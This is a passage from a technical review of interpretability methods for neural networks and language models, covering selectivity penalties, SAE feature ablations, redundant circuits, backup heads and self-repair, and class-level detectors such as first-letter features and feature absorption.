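| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 10 times | about −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy in every network, and at the strongest setting ResNet18 fell from about 52% to about 25%.

A network could keep its selectivity in combinations of units, where the penalty doesn't apply. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had mostly not shifted into combinations. However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which is a significant exception because selectivity is normally highest in the late layers.

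These experiments show that a network can classify images well with very few selective units. They don't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units, and a researcher analyzing an existing network needs to know whether it does. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) uses the same results to suggest that single-neuron selectivity may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. This seems too strong for a given trained network, given the bed and waterfall units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training data, so some of the selective units in a finished network may be left over from a stage when the network depended on them more.

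### Deleting single-token features from language models

Cho and colleagues ran the largest test of clean components in language models. In 178 of 208 layer tests, deleting single-token features lowered the logits of the features' own tokens significantly more than deleting random control features did, after correction for multiple tests. At each position where a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution (the coefficient times the direction) from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its token's logit. Each feature's control came from the same SAE and had an average activation between half and twice the feature's own.

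Matching on activity makes this result informative, and the difference held even among the features with the weakest activations. But the 208 tests used features chosen by the other detector, not by the purity thresholds. That detector picks features whose direction lies close to the vector for one token, and removing such a direction might lower that token's logit almost automatically. To check, Cho and colleagues compared the features with controls that lay equally close to a token's vector, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

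The choice of output measure also favours the clean features. A feature with one trigger should have most of its effect on the one token the test measures, while a feature with ten triggers may spread its effect over ten tokens, so the test would measure only part of it. The result is therefore closer to that of Zhou and colleagues than to that of Morcos and colleagues. Single-token features matter for their own tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether they matter more than other features to the model's predictions in general.

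Significance is also easy to reach with this many features. Over half of the single-token features in six models responded to ordinary nouns. Only 13% of those moved their token's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of the features that responded to numbers and digits.

The effect of deleting a feature depends on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B, with one set of SAEs, deleting a feature lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early deletions instead disturbed the layers between the feature and the output, and their total downstream disruption was 4 to 16 times that of late deletions. Ranking features only by their effect on the final logit will therefore put early features near the bottom, even though deleting them changes more of the model's internal computation.

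The effect also depends on who trained the SAE. Cho and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer directly into token scores, to test whether the feature's token kept roughly its old rank after the deletion, allowing the rank to at most double. The token did so for 98% of features with the LlamaScope SAEs, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, and for 62% and 71% with the GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models. Yet the deletions in Llama-3.1-8B passed the significance test in 31 of 32 layers. Deleting these features reliably lowers the token's logit but usually changes its rank little, so whether they count as necessary depends on the measure.

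In that comparison, the base models differ as well as the SAEs. Gemma-3-1B allows a cleaner comparison, because both kinds of SAE were tested on the same network. With GemmaScope SAEs, 9 of its 26 layers passed the significance test, and with BatchTopK SAEs, 18 of 25 did. Cho and colleagues tried to attribute the difference to the activation function, the rule by which an SAE decides which coefficients are above zero, but a controlled comparison of activation functions gave a difference in the opposite direction. That leaves the rest of the training recipe, the training data and the number of features as possible causes. Whether a feature appears to matter may therefore depend as much on the SAE as on the model.

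### Word forms and word senses

A component can be perfectly clean and still not track the distinction that matters. A neuron that fires on every "bank" and nothing else has a lexical purity of 1.0, but it fires whether the word means a lender or a riverside. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured how common such neurons are, using 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and sentences in which people had marked the meaning of each word.

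They first looked for form detectors, meaning neurons that respond consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to other words. This step used no information about meaning. They then scored every neuron on how well it separates two senses of a word:

sense selectivity = |average on sense A − average on sense B| / standard deviation

Neurons that scored above 2 counted as sense-selective, and reasonably active neurons that scored below 0.5 counted as sense-blind. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. The second figure is low partly because sense-selective neurons are rare overall, making up fewer than 1% of all neurons.

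Ait Hou and Hwa ran the ablation test on 53 ambiguous words and four groups of 142 neurons. They replaced each group's activations at the ambiguous word with their averages, then measured the change in perplexity on sentences that used each of the word's two senses. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise means the ablation made its predictions worse. They defined specificity as the gap between the changes for the two senses.

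| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

Ablating the neurons for sense B worked as hoped, with a specificity of 2.52, about ten times that of the sense-blind neurons. The result for sense A is much weaker. Ablating random neurons changed perplexity on the sense-A sentences by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from ablating the neurons that supposedly handle that sense. The sense-blind neurons were no more specific than random ones.

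So a filter that counts words would keep many neurons whose removal barely affects how GPT-2 handles the meaning of the word. Ait Hou and Hwa think these neurons probably represent the word before the model has determined which sense applies, and a circuit for spelling or copying might well need them. Whether a clean neuron matters again depends on the behaviour being studied.

The advantage of sense-selective neurons also shrinks in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating them changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating the same number of sense-blind or random neurons. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The absolute changes were tiny in models of all sizes.

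### Rankings that are stable and wrong

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested how far getting the same ranking of components on new text justifies trusting that ranking. It compared seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. None of the seven measures purity, but one ranks rows by their average activation. Like a purity filter, that method uses the rows' responses rather than their effects.

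For each method they set the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero and measured perplexity, then did the same with the highest-ranked 30%. A good ranking should give a low figure the first time and a high one the second. They also checked stability by comparing the ranking from 8 text samples with the ranking from 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Ranking method | Stability (rank correlation) | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
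|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (weights times input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.4 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.3 million |
| The last two combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.5 million |

The last three methods in the table are attribution methods, which trace the model's output back to its parts. The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at identifying rows that could be removed with little harm to the model. Removing the rows that average activation ranked as least important made the model predict text worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

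The layer-matched controls give mixed support for attribution. Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as each attribution method had, but chose the rows within the layer at random. For integrated gradients, this raised perplexity from 97.8 to 1,301, so the method does identify which rows matter. For relevance propagation, random rows gave a perplexity of 459, which is better than the 830.4 from the rows the method chose. Relevance propagation's advantage over average activation on this measure therefore seems to come entirely from choosing the right layers. Without the controls, that advantage would have seemed to come from finding individual rows.

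Eswar and colleagues call a ranking faithful if removing its top rows has the intended effect and removing random rows from the same layers does not. They point out that this is enough for shrinking or editing a model. Reading the top rows as the model's mechanism would also require evidence that the rows are necessary, and their audit doesn't test that.

### A filter that caught what accuracy missed

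Filtering can be useful when it comes after a causal search. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for the attention heads that models use to copy a website's IP address out of a record in the prompt. They ablated every candidate head in three Qwen models and two Gemma models and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. In each model, they then patched the 50 strongest heads and kept the best 20 whose removal hurt this task more than it hurt three other tasks, such as a question about the website's category.

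Kadir and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each head's activations and discarded the head if the classifier often gave false positives on prompts that mention network terms but don't ask for an address. Between one and nine heads passed this filter in each model. They used these heads to build a detector for when a model is retrieving network information, and compared it with a detector built from all 20 heads.

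The filter made little difference on the usual measures. Held-out accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and both detectors ranked positive examples above negative ones essentially every time. Kadir and colleagues also tested the detectors on the question "What is the IP address of this website?" without supplying a record, so there was nothing to retrieve. The unfiltered detector raised an alarm on every such prompt in all five models, so the wording of the question was enough to trigger it. Filtering reduced these false alarms to zero in the three Qwen models but left them at 100% in the two Gemma models.

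Kadir and colleagues also tried the filtered detectors on trivia questions and found the same split. The Gemma detectors flagged 16 to 17% of the questions, and the Qwen detectors flagged almost none.

It is less certain that cleanliness caused the improvement. The filtered sets are also much smaller, and a detector with one head has fewer ways to pick up the wording than a detector with 20. Testing random subsets of the 20 heads, equal in size to the filtered set, would separate the two explanations. The study includes a random-head control, but it tests whether the heads can cause the answer, not whether they respond to the wording.

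A component that looks clean on held-out data can also fail on data from a different source. In Qwen3.5-9B, one dimension of one head's output perfectly separated positive from negative examples on the original data. On internet address records from another source, it did worse than chance, while the detector built from whole heads remained perfect.

### A validation task that was too easy

Removing components can also be a practical test, because deleting the right features should fix a known fault. Marks and colleagues tried this with a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell nurses' biographies from professors'. In the training data every nurse was a woman and every professor a man, so the classifier learned to rely on gender and was only 63% accurate on data without that pattern. A person examined the SAE features with the largest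 estimated effect on the classifier and marked those about gender. Deleting the 55 marked features raised accuracy to 88.5%, compared with 93% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, turns such results into a score:

score = (accuracy after deletion − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced data − biased accuracy)

SHIFT recovered 25.5 of the 30 missing points, a score of 0.85. This looks like evidence that the SAEs had found the model's concept of gender.

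Critics replied that the task doesn't need a concept of gender. In these biographies gender shows up mostly in a few words, such as "she", "his" and "Mr". Ten of the 55 features came from the start of the model, before any layer had combined information from different words, so they could only reflect individual tokens. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, a score of 0.75. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84%, and did much worse on the group of biographies that the classifier found hardest. The critics then tried a method without SAEs. They deleted the gendered words from the training text, trained a new classifier on an early layer and got 93.7%.

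The experiment could not have distinguished a rich set of features from a list of pronoun detectors, because both would have passed. This does not show that SHIFT fails or that the other 45 features are meaningless. The same problem affects any purity filter that selects single-token features. If researchers test the selected features on a task that a few words can solve, the features will look causally important, but the result will provide no evidence about the mechanisms that the filter removed.

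*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later automated the procedure by replacing the human reader with a language model, and compared scores with and without the readability check. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81, and the language model judged most of the features chosen for their effect to be interpretable. The check therefore changes little on this kind of task. A harder test would use a distinction that no list of words can capture, such as the difference between a correct answer and one that merely agrees with the user.

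## Searching for redundant and distributed mechanisms

Ranking components by causal effect avoids the bias of a purity filter but can introduce another. Most searches score components one at a time while leaving the rest of the network intact, which favours components that work alone. They can miss every part of a mechanism in which several components do the same job, or in which many components each do a little of it.

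### What single ablations miss

Suppose that neurons A₁ and A₂ both feed neuron B, which acts as an OR gate and is on whenever at least one of them is on. When both are on, ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other keeps B on, but ablating both turns B off. Each neuron therefore scores zero on its own, although the pair produces the whole output. Lowering the selection threshold can't separate these neurons from ones that do nothing, since those also score zero.

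Now suppose that 40 neurons each contribute 2.5% of an effect and the contributions add up. A search with a 5% threshold drops all 40, and with them the whole effect. A 2% threshold would separate them from neurons with no effect if researchers could measure each contribution exactly, but scores from a limited number of prompts are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5%, only about 23 of the 40 would pass, along with about 2,100 of every 10,000 neurons that have no effect. Ablating the 40 together would produce an effect 40 times that standard deviation, but the researcher would first need to know which 40 to ablate.

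### Redundant causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the theory of causation behind ablation. In this theory, from the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. This test fails when an effect has two causes that are each sufficient, which is called overdetermination. If Suzy and Billy hit a bottle with rocks at the same moment, and each rock alone would have broken it, the test implies that neither rock broke the bottle, because the other would have broken it anyway.

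A network can have this problem without an exact OR gate. Two neurons may each push a third almost to its maximum activation, so the second adds little. Narrow data can have a similar effect. If one component detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, both may help the model name a country, and they can look interchangeable on a small set of questions.

Preemption is a related situation in which one cause stops another from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Mueller says that ordinary ablation finds the first cause and misses the backup. This seems too optimistic, because if the backup fully restores the output, ablating either cause alone leaves the output unchanged and the search misses both.

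Mueller also argues that dependence isn't always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Likewise, component A can strongly affect component B, and B can strongly affect the output, while ablating A barely changes the output. Dependence is guaranteed to be transitive if A can set B to any of its values and every path from A to the output passes through B. Mueller thinks few neurons, heads or SAE features meet such conditions.

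A search that scores every component by its effect on the final output will leave gaps in the middle of a circuit. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. In layer 3 of that circuit, a feature for "the next number" appeared with no incoming connections. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new search found features for particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. It also found features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts in that dataset, so tracing effects on an intermediate feature explains more of the circuit but adds clutter.

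Mueller recommends keeping some components that affect other parts of the circuit even if they have little effect on the output, and using more varied data to remove irrelevant ones. To find redundant causes, he suggests ablating a component when it is active and giving it a high activation when it is not. He also recommends greedy searches over sets of components and testing methods on toy models with built-in redundancy.

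Mueller argues that missing even a few components could be a problem, because models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. The missing components would then not be a random sample. He concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each component is detectable.

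### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, turns the idea of intervening in both directions into a search method. It sorts the connections entering a component into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' separate contributions add up.

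Noising corrupts one connection in a normal run, and denoising restores one in a corrupted run. In the OR gate above, restoring either A₁ or A₂ alone turns B on, so denoising finds both inputs, which noising misses. In an AND gate, noising finds both inputs and denoising misses them, because corrupting either input turns B off but restoring only one does not turn it on.

| Gate with two inputs | Corrupt one input | Restore one input | Which search finds the inputs |
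|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost | No change | Noising only |
| OR | No change | Output restored | Denoising only |
| ADDER | Part of output lost | Part of output restored | Both |

Chen and colleagues ran both searches and labeled each connection by which search found it. They checked the labels on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task by ablating one or two connections into the same component. The table gives the remaining effect as KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ.

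| Gate | Both connections kept | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

The OR row closely matches the pattern that Mueller said nobody had shown. Part of the match follows from the selection, since a connection gets the OR label only if noising didn't detect it. The informative result is that the effect disappears when both connections are ablated. But these ablations can't show whether the two connections drive the component at the same time or one takes over when the other is ablated.

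The gates also explain why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. To reproduce the model's output, a circuit needs only one input to each OR gate, and a search that rewards small circuits will drop the others. Removing the circuit eliminates the behaviour only if the circuit includes every input to each OR gate and at least one input to each AND gate.

With noising alone, ACDC keeps only one of the two inputs to an OR gate, because removing one makes the other essential. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the search, so two runs can return different circuits that fit the data equally well. A learned mask also keeps only one, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. Edge attribution patching finds neither, because it scores each input while the other is still on.

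To test completeness, Chen and colleagues removed each method's circuit from the model and measured the accuracy that remained on the Mary and John task. Lower is better. These results are for circuits of 1,000 connections:

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Learned mask | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

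Denoising alone accounts for most of the improvement, but its circuits reproduced the model's output much less faithfully than those from noising. Combining the two produced circuits that did about as well as those from noising, and the results were also more consistent across random seeds. The combined search takes at most twice as much compute as the original method.

This approach solves the OR gate but not the 40 neurons. Corrupting one of them removes 2.5% of the effect and restoring one brings back 2.5%, so a 5% threshold drops all of them in both searches. The approach can also miss mixed gates. Suppose B is on if A₁ and A₂ are both on, or if A₃ and A₄ are both on. Corrupting any one input when all four are on leaves B on, because the other pair is intact, and restoring any one when all four are off leaves B off. A greedy search would recover some of these inputs, but scoring them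 one at a time would miss all four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme also doesn't cover other gates, such as XOR (on when exactly one of two inputs is on).

ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of gate in GPT-2 small, while the learned mask found mostly ADDER connections, so we can infer little about the model from these counts. The roles of the connected heads are more informative. OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, and AND gates usually joined heads that do different jobs, as we would expect if the labels track real redundancy.

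### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of redundancy came when Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name mover heads in the Mary and John circuit. They knocked out all three known heads at once, and the model's margin fell by only 5% because other heads were now writing the right name into the output.

After knocking out the name movers, Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads that then had the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The normal behaviour of those last two would have been a poor guide to what they do when the name movers are missing.

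Wang and colleagues could not have justified including the backup heads, or the heads that oppose the right answer, on faithfulness alone. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit. The smaller circuit did worse than the published one only when they removed parts from both the circuit being tested and the full model.

They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so the behaviour does not require dropout.

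McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation should also disrupt later layers.

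Later layers made up for part of the loss, restoring about 70% of it in the middle of the network, where this effect was strongest. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 10 to the logit would lower the logit by only 3. McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components by total effect gives a distorted picture of the intact network, and that the important ones may be the most robust to ablation. They ablated whole layers in one model, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to individual heads or neurons.

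This recovery had two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, as the backup heads do. Late MLPs, which normally suppress the model's top answer, also suppressed it less when the ablation had already weakened it. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the recovery came from the MLPs.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) builds a general account on this kind of opposition and tests it in four instruction-tuned models and on the Mary and John circuit. It proposes that compensation is a fixed property of the intact model, which ablation only exposes. Suppose an early component adds 10 to a logit and a later one always cancels 70% of whatever the first one adds, leaving a net contribution of 3. Deleting the first component also removes the cancellation of 7, so the output falls by 3. A researcher who expected a fall of 10 would report 7 points of self-repair, although no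 other component has taken over the deleted one's role. If this account is right, the total effect of 3 is a fair measure of what the component contributes, and the direct effect of 10 overstates it.

There is also evidence of opposition in ordinary runs, without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose that of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2. At that similarity, if two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, the second undoes about a fifth of what the first wrote. Patrawala and colleagues also found that when they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

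The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, so the results of that work on redundancy may not carry over to other model families.

Released opposition doesn't seem to explain everything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads copy information from earlier in the text. Heads that normally suppress copying grew weaker with each removal and had almost stopped by the tenth, as the opposition account predicts. But backup heads also contributed more. A second test kept the retrieval heads and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads barely responded, so the loss of that input can't be what triggers them.

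Whether backups belong in a circuit depends on what the circuit is for. An account of how GPT-2 small normally finishes the sentence can give them a minor role. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to include them, or the model will still produce the right name.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Arithmetic may be closer to the case of the 40 neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple numerical patterns and make answers that fit those patterns more likely.

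Suppose a network answers 37 + 25 by combining two rules. Five neurons each add 0.2 points to every answer from 60 to 69, and another five each add 0.2 points to every answer ending in 2. The correct answer, 62, gets 2 points and no other answer gets more than 1, although no neuron calculates the sum. Ablating one neuron lowers 62 to 1.8 points, which is still well ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. Ablating all five neurons that favour the sixties leaves 62 tied with 52, 72 and every other answer ending in 2. A detector for either rule would have to combine several neurons.

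*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* assigns one neuron in layer 30 to two heuristics, one for results that match the digit pattern 005 and one for results between 4 and 6. Of the ten numbers this neuron promotes most, the top three (5, 005 and 05) fit both descriptions, but most of the other seven, including 948 and 891, fit neither. A label for the neuron's role in arithmetic therefore leaves out much of what it writes to the output.

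### Searching for groups

Finding redundant and distributed mechanisms requires intervening on several components at once. The simplest method is to ablate groups chosen in advance, such as all the heads with the same role or all the neurons that respond to the same class of inputs. If ablating a group has a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each member alone, the members are probably redundant. If the two are about equal, the members' contributions are probably additive.

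A researcher who doesn't know the groups can remove the strongest components and then score the rest again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. It measured the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ordering. For the eight known backup heads, the AUC was 0.60 with scores from the intact model and 0.94 with scores taken after the removal.

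This is a large improvement, but the test is somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues identified those eight heads by their influence after the same knockout, so a method that repeats the knockout should rank them highly. Conditional scoring also needs a first component to remove. In a perfect OR gate, single ablations give every input a score of zero, so they can't identify that component unless the researcher also uses denoising or measures direct effects.

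A joint mask needs no starting point because it adjusts all the components at once. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* trained masks over SAE features at four places in the residual stream and compared them with a method that scores each feature separately and applies a threshold. In one task, the model reads a Python dictionary and must predict an error message if the requested name is missing. Separate scoring never recovered half of the model's performance on this task, while the mask did much better with the same number of features. The two methods were closer on subject-verb agreement.

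The masks were not more complete, though. Removing either method's circuit brought performance close to zero, and removing the one found by separate scoring sometimes brought it slightly closer. This fits the gate account, since masks are trained to reproduce the output with few components, and redundant ones don't help with that. The size penalty also acts as a hidden threshold. If the penalty for keeping a component outweighs the benefit of reproducing 2.5% of the effect, the mask will drop all 40 neurons too.

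The search also has to allow for components that lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues found two such heads, both of which attend to the right name. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the right name's margin over the wrong one and these heads subtract 2. The full model's margin is 3, while a circuit without the opposing heads has a margin of 5 and appears to be 167% faithful. A search for components whose removal hurts performance will rank the opposing heads last, because removing them helps.

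Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, dealt with this by filling a set share of the circuit with the highest-scoring positive connections and choosing the rest by absolute score. The best share differed between models and tasks, so it needs tuning each time. The sign of a score is sometimes unreliable. When they computed the scores on ten samples of the same data, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others.

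Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual greedy selection with integer programming, which finds the set of connections with the highest total score that still forms a connected circuit. Together with the rule for positive connections, this made circuits more faithful to the model's behaviour in four of six tests, by less than 5% each time, and less faithful in the other two. The small gain is not surprising, because although the program chooses the connections jointly, it maximises a sum of separate scores, so an OR input with a score of zero still adds nothing. They suspect that the scores are the problem, because the program found much higher totals than the greedy method without a matching gain in faithfulness.

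### The cost and risk of large ablations

No method can test every combination, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. The 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only pairs is manageable for the 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, but the neurons of Gemma-2-2B form about 29 billion. Conditional scoring needs far fewer tests. Scoring all 144 heads, removing three and scoring the other 141 takes 285 ablations, although the result depends on which heads the researcher removes first.

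Larger ablations are also more likely to put the model into a state that no real input produces. Mueller repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a point they never reach. Replacing many components with their averages creates more of these unrealistic combinations. Replacement values that all come from a single real prompt are consistent with each other, but they may still conflict with the components that the researcher did not replace.

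These results can be hard to interpret. GPT-2 small fails at the Mary and John task when all 11 MLPs after the first are knocked out, but Wang and colleagues found that it could still do the task with any one of them knocked out. The later MLPs may share a job that the task needs, or the model may stop working altogether without them, in which case the failure isn't specific to this task. Knocking out random groups of several sizes, and also testing each damaged model on an unrelated task, would help distinguish the two explanations.

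## Building a detector for a whole class of inputs

One way to choose a group of components to test together is to start from a class of inputs, such as all words that begin with S, and look for the components that together handle it. If the search works, the result is a causal class-level detector, a set of components that responds across the class and that changes the model's output for that class when intervened on. This phrase is a description, not an established term. The procedure combines steps that researchers have mostly used separately.

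Researchers have to define the class of inputs before they search for a detector, as an older study shows. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if no more than five tokens could trigger it, if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was present, and if those tokens caused at least 95% of its activations. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 such neurons. These thresholds for recall and precision are strict, but each neuron's own responses determined which tokens counted as its class. A token that the neuron often missed dropped off its list, whereas those misses would have lowered the neuron's score if the researcher had fixed the class beforehand.

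### The procedure

The researcher first defines the class and collects non-members that resemble the members in everything except the defining property. For words that begin with S, these could be words of similar length and frequency that begin with other letters. The choice of non-members changes what the test measures. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of corrupting the Mary and John sentence with a random name. The model then has to score the right name above a random one, which is easier than scoring Mary above John.

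Next, the researcher sets aside some members of the class for testing. These should be words that don't appear in training, because a detector that had memorised the training words would pass a test on new sentences containing them. For the Mary and John task, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set whose names and objects don't appear in the public data.

The researcher then ablates each component on the remaining members and ranks the components by their average effect. By this measure, neuron Q from the earlier example would rank above the purer neuron P. Recording how the effect is spread across words also helps, since an average of 0.4 could come from 0.4 on every word or 2.0 on one word in five.

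To combine components, the researcher can keep adding whichever one most improves the result on members that the set still misses. Another method is a k-sparse probe, a simple classifier that may use only k components. The held-out words then give the detector's precision and recall, which researchers often combine into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common the class is. A detector that catches 90% of members and fires on 2% of non-members has a precision of 98% if half the test words are members. If only 5% are, its precision is 70%.

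So far the detector has only been shown to respond to the right words. Three interventions test whether the model uses it:

| Test | Intervention | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the detector on members | The model stops treating them as members |
| Sufficiency | Activate the detector on non-members | The model treats them as members |
| Specificity | Ablate the detector on non-members and other tasks | Little changes |

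Finally, the researcher repeats the interventions with many random sets of components, matched to the detector in size, layer and activity.

The output can be a step inside the circuit rather than the model's final answer. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) studied prompts that demonstrate a task through examples. It found SAE features that fire almost exclusively on the answers in those examples, including one that detects countries. Ablating such features substantially reduced the activation of later features that carry out the task, which is evidence that the earlier features are necessary for that step. The experiment used the strongest pair of features for each task, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

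### A detector for words that start with S

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) carried out much of this procedure for first letters. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by another word whose first letter the model had to give. They scored each answer as the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

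For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at the word, and they tested it on a held-out 20% of the words. They then found the SAE feature closest to each probe's direction. No SAE's features classified words as well as the probes did. SAEs that activate few features per token had letter detectors with high precision and low recall, and SAEs that activate many had the reverse.

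Feature 6510 in layer 3 looks like a good detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Feature 1085 points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating it lowered the score for S by more than 6, while ablating any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. Chanin and colleagues then removed the "starts with S" part from feature 1085 and ablated what was left. The effect disappeared, so the model was using that part to spell the word.

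This is feature absorption, and it would cause two errors in a purity filter. Feature 1085 would probably pass as a clean detector for "short", a label that leaves out its role in spelling. Feature 6510 would probably fail, because many different words trigger its strongest responses.

Absorption also makes the held-out words essential. If "short" is among them, a search over the training words can't find feature 1085, because it doesn't activate on any of those words. The detector will then miss "short", which lowers its recall on the held-out words. The researcher could fix every miss on the training words by adding one more feature each time, but that would produce a list of words rather than a detector for the letter.

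Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by turning off the feature for the word's real first letter and setting the feature for another letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often replaced the letter, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since turning off feature 6510 has no effect on words where it is already off.

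### Why a sparsity penalty causes absorption

The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" has to activate both on that word and incur a sparsity penalty for each. It can reduce the penalty by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off when "short" appears.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. The model represents "short" as s + w and other S words as s. The number δ measures absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

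| Feature | Activation on "short" | Activation on other S words | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | 1 − δ | 1 | s |
| "Short" | 1 | 0 | w + δs |

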